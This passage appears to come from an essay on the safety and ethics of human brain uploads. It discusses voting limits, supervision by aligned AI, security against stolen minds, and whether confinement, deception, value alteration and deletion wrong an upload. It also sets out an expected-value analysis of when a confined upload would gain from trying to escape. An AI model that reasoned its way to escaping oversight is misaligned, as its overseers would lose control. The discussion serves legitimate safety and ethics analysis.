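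The forum writer who compared alignment to love proposes an election rule, "one upload, one vote", under which all copies of a person share the single vote that the biological person had. If the original survives the scan, she shares it too. This would remove the political reason to make copies, because even a billion copies of an acquisitive person would have only one vote between them.

The line could still buy up computers, newspapers and politicians. The rule would also seem less fair as the copies became more different. If one copy of the director had spent thirty years nursing and another thirty years trading bonds, they might disagree about most things, yet each would have only half a vote. The writer would also divide human rights among the copies, which makes much less sense, because a millionth of a right not to be tortured protects nobody.

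The writer suggests either forbidding uploads from making themselves faster or cleverer, or allowing it only on certain conditions. An upload might have to give up its mental privacy, accept changes that made it less selfish, or work under close supervision by a well-aligned AI. Supervision would in effect give the director a new board. This addresses the gap in her record most directly, but it works only if the supervisor is trustworthy and clever enough to keep up with her.

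Hanson thinks people should worry less about the values of future minds and more about the law. In a post that *Superintelligence 22* quotes, he compares humanity to someone choosing a country to retire to. That person would care much more about low prices and protection from theft than about how its residents answered a survey on their values. He hopes that minds far more capable than people would respect human property if they settled their own disputes under the same law.

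A good legal system would deal with instrumental reasons better than selection or drugs could, because an upload that can earn and own things has less need to seize them. It would also let uploads compete without fighting. But powerful uploads might apply one law to themselves and another to everyone else, as colonial governments often did.

### Openness and stolen minds

All these limits depend on computer security. If thieves copied the director's file, they could run a thousand copies of her at any speed and change her motives, however carefully the project had chosen her. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that much of the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners of computing time can enforce their rights to it, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries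 if others can easily steal that time.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour publishing the methods and software for emulation. Openness should make emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. A plausible reason is that openness stops any one government or company from having the only uploads, and lets outsiders look for faults. But if the computers are insecure, thieves could use the published software with stolen files and computing time. The argument for openness applies to methods and programs, so a project could follow it while keeping the director's own scan private.

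*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the essay that warned about partial emulations, is more pessimistic. It predicts that people working on emulation in secret would be too isolated to make AI safe, and that those working publicly would mostly help others build more capable AI.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Feygin and colleagues want early research for a similar reason. Computers have become much faster since these papers came out, so some of that advantage is already gone.

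Openness would help ensure that the director wasn't the only upload in the world if she turned out badly. If she turned out well, security would help prevent anyone from stealing her, but neither measure would make her more honest.

### What if the safety measures are wrong?

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad argue that measures such as copying, testing and deleting an AI system could seriously wrong it if it has interests of its own. They imagine a company that builds an AI called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and they describe ten ways the company may wrong her, from creating her for its own purposes to giving her no vote. Four of these are most relevant to plans for keeping uploads safe.

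| Measure | Why a company might use it | Why it might wrong Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | To limit the harm she could do | She is innocent, and a comfortable prison is still a prison |
| Deception | To see how she behaves when she thinks she is free | Her choices and relationships may be fake without her knowing |
| Altering her values | To remove dangerous motives | Doing this to a human would be brainwashing |
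| Deletion | To get rid of versions that behave badly | Each version may be a separate person |

An ordinary upload would have an even clearer claim to decent treatment than Emma. Emma begins as an incoherent average of many brains and takes millions of subjective years to become a functioning mind. A good copy of the director would wake up with the director's memories, friendships and plans.

Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 percent or more, though some people will doubt that software can feel anything. They consider it unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter about as much as a human's below 1 percent. Even a 1 percent chance would require a justification, since people would never let an airline impose that risk on its passengers.

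The company might reply that Emma's life is good overall and that she wouldn't exist without the tests. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would make up for the harm, given how many people buy cheap meat from animals that had bad lives. They also borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her in the nose. And a happy life for the final version of Emma doesn't benefit the earlier versions that the company deleted.

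A company might also reply that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasoned like this, they would create the race they all feared. This is a good answer to a company with a comfortable lead, but it is less convincing if a cruel rival is a month behind and nobody can make it sign an agreement. Even then, the company would have to show that mistreating Emma helped it stay ahead.

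Self-defence is a weak justification for deleting dangerous versions of Emma, because the company created her knowing that she might be dangerous. Many of the versions it deleted were also too confused to threaten anyone. Bradley and Saad compare these deletions to killing innocent scientists because someone might misuse their skills.

They seem too strict about confinement. In their view, imprisoning an innocent person is wrong however much freedom the person has inside the prison. Yet governments sometimes quarantine people who have done nothing wrong but may carry a dangerous infection, and most of us accept this if it is brief and somebody independent can end it. A few months of restrictions on a newly uploaded director might be acceptable on similar terms, but the ten million subjective years that Emma spends in one stage of her training would not be.

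### Could the director agree to it beforehand?

Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give valid consent. The company shapes the mind that would have to consent, and it can't fully inform her about tests that depend on deceiving her. The director is in a better position, because she can discuss the terms before anyone scans her brain. She could even agree to some deception, as patients in drug trials do when they accept that they may receive a placebo without knowing it.

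Patients can leave a trial, however. Feygin and colleagues worry that someone might regret being uploaded and be unable to undo it. They also ask whether an emulation would have to honour a contract it had no part in signing. The director's copy would remember signing, which is some reason to hold it to the contract, but the copy would have to live with the terms and the original might not. A right to withdraw would make her earlier consent more meaningful, as long as withdrawing didn't mean deletion.

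Engineers might try to avoid the problem by creating minds that enjoy whatever people ask of them. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that takes intense pleasure in plunging into the sun to collect data. Bradley and Saad doubt that building Sun Probe would be right, partly because a mind should have a chance to reconsider its values. They add that nobody could give Emma such values from the start, because those values would have to emerge from her long training.

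A member of the reading group asked whether it would be worse to create a mind that doesn't want to serve and then force it to. It probably would be, but the director already exists and has her own values. Making her love servitude would mean changing someone who had never wanted to be a servant, and paying her would be simpler. But if she asked for relief from panic attacks, providing it would look more like medicine than brainwashing.

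Deletion is harder to make acceptable. Keeping a backup of every version would avoid destroying anyone for good, but Bradley and Saad ask how the company would decide when to make backups, and what would stop someone from eventually deleting them. Regularly restarting an upload from a saved file might protect it from value drift, but raises the same difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that short-lived digital minds could be mature adults who could have lived far longer. If dying young is a great loss, these minds would have an especially strong claim to more time.

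### Uploads that want to be free

One writer on digital minds distinguishes willing servants, who are content to be property, from minds that want self-determination. The director would be the second kind. From the moment she woke up, she would want to choose her work, be paid for it and decide who could switch her off.

People might grant uploads these rights out of sympathy, or a court might rule that existing laws already covered them. The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* predicted that, within ten years of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would support protecting them from harm and about a third would support giving them civil rights. The forum writer who proposed "one upload, one vote" thinks the only options are to prevent uploading or to give uploads full or nearly full human rights. The writer argues that anyone who expected to become a second-class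 citizen would refuse to be uploaded, unless it was the only way to avoid death, and would campaign for uploads' rights while still alive.

Free uploads might endanger humans without wishing them harm. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to support one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, a total of 120 months of digital life. If uploads also outnumbered humans, a kind and fair-minded government might conclude that it should spend most of its resources on uploads. The director made similar decisions whenever her hospital couldn't afford every treatment.

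One suggested remedy is to give humans and digital minds separate territories, with humans keeping sole political control of Earth. Digital minds could visit and work there but not vote. This might prevent them from outvoting humans in every election, but the director's family and hospital are on Earth, so she would lose her vote in the place she cared about most.

Some rights would fit more easily with safety. Gizmodo raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time, so it can take part in ordinary society. The director would benefit from this right, because if she ran much slower, she would see her friends grow old in what felt like a few months. The right would also be compatible with a rule against running much faster than everyone else.

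### Giving an upload something to lose

Mistreatment could make a trustworthy upload dangerous. In Carlsmith's analysis, whether an agent seeks power depends partly on how satisfied it is with what it gets by behaving honestly. Suppose the director's upload values a successful escape at 100, getting caught at 0, and her present life at 90. She gains from trying to escape only if her chance of success is above 90 percent. If mistreatment made her value her present life less, that threshold would fall.

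Now suppose her frightened owners confine her so harshly that she values her life at 5. The confinement cuts her chance of escape from 50 to 10 percent, but it also gives her a reason to try, because she now gains from any attempt with more than a 5 percent chance of success. Her scruples might still stop her, but people tend to feel less bound by rules that others use to exploit them.

Deception causes a similar problem. If the director discovered that several earlier offers of freedom had been tests, she would have little reason to believe a genuine one. Her owners would then find it hard to make a deal with her when they most needed to.

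Decent treatment therefore addresses the instrumental reasons for seeking power. Wages, a secure supply of computing, and a lawyer whom the company couldn't dismiss would give the director more to lose. Bradley and Saad consider having a welfare officer defend an emulation's interests inside the company. They think this may be necessary but far from sufficient, because the officer couldn't give the director a say in the laws she lived under.

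They also suggest legal protections, and a tax based on two factors multiplied together: how strongly a system shows signs of having moral interests, and how badly its treatment would wrong it. A human upload would presumably score near the maximum on the first factor, so its owner could reduce the tax only by treating it better. They would also consider a worldwide moratorium on more advanced AI and emulation until there was an adequate plan for both safety and fair treatment. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* says there is a case for pausing the research that leads to uploading, but notes that the same work in neuroscience and imaging also benefits medicine. A ban on uploading would avoid wronging any upload, but it would be hard on a dying person who wanted to become one.

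Treating the director well would not show what she would do with unchecked power, since plenty of comfortable people have abused it. But refusing her such power needn't be unfair, because nobody else should have it either. If she had one vote, ran at roughly human speed and could appeal to a court that could also restrain her, she would live much as she did when she answered to the hospital board.
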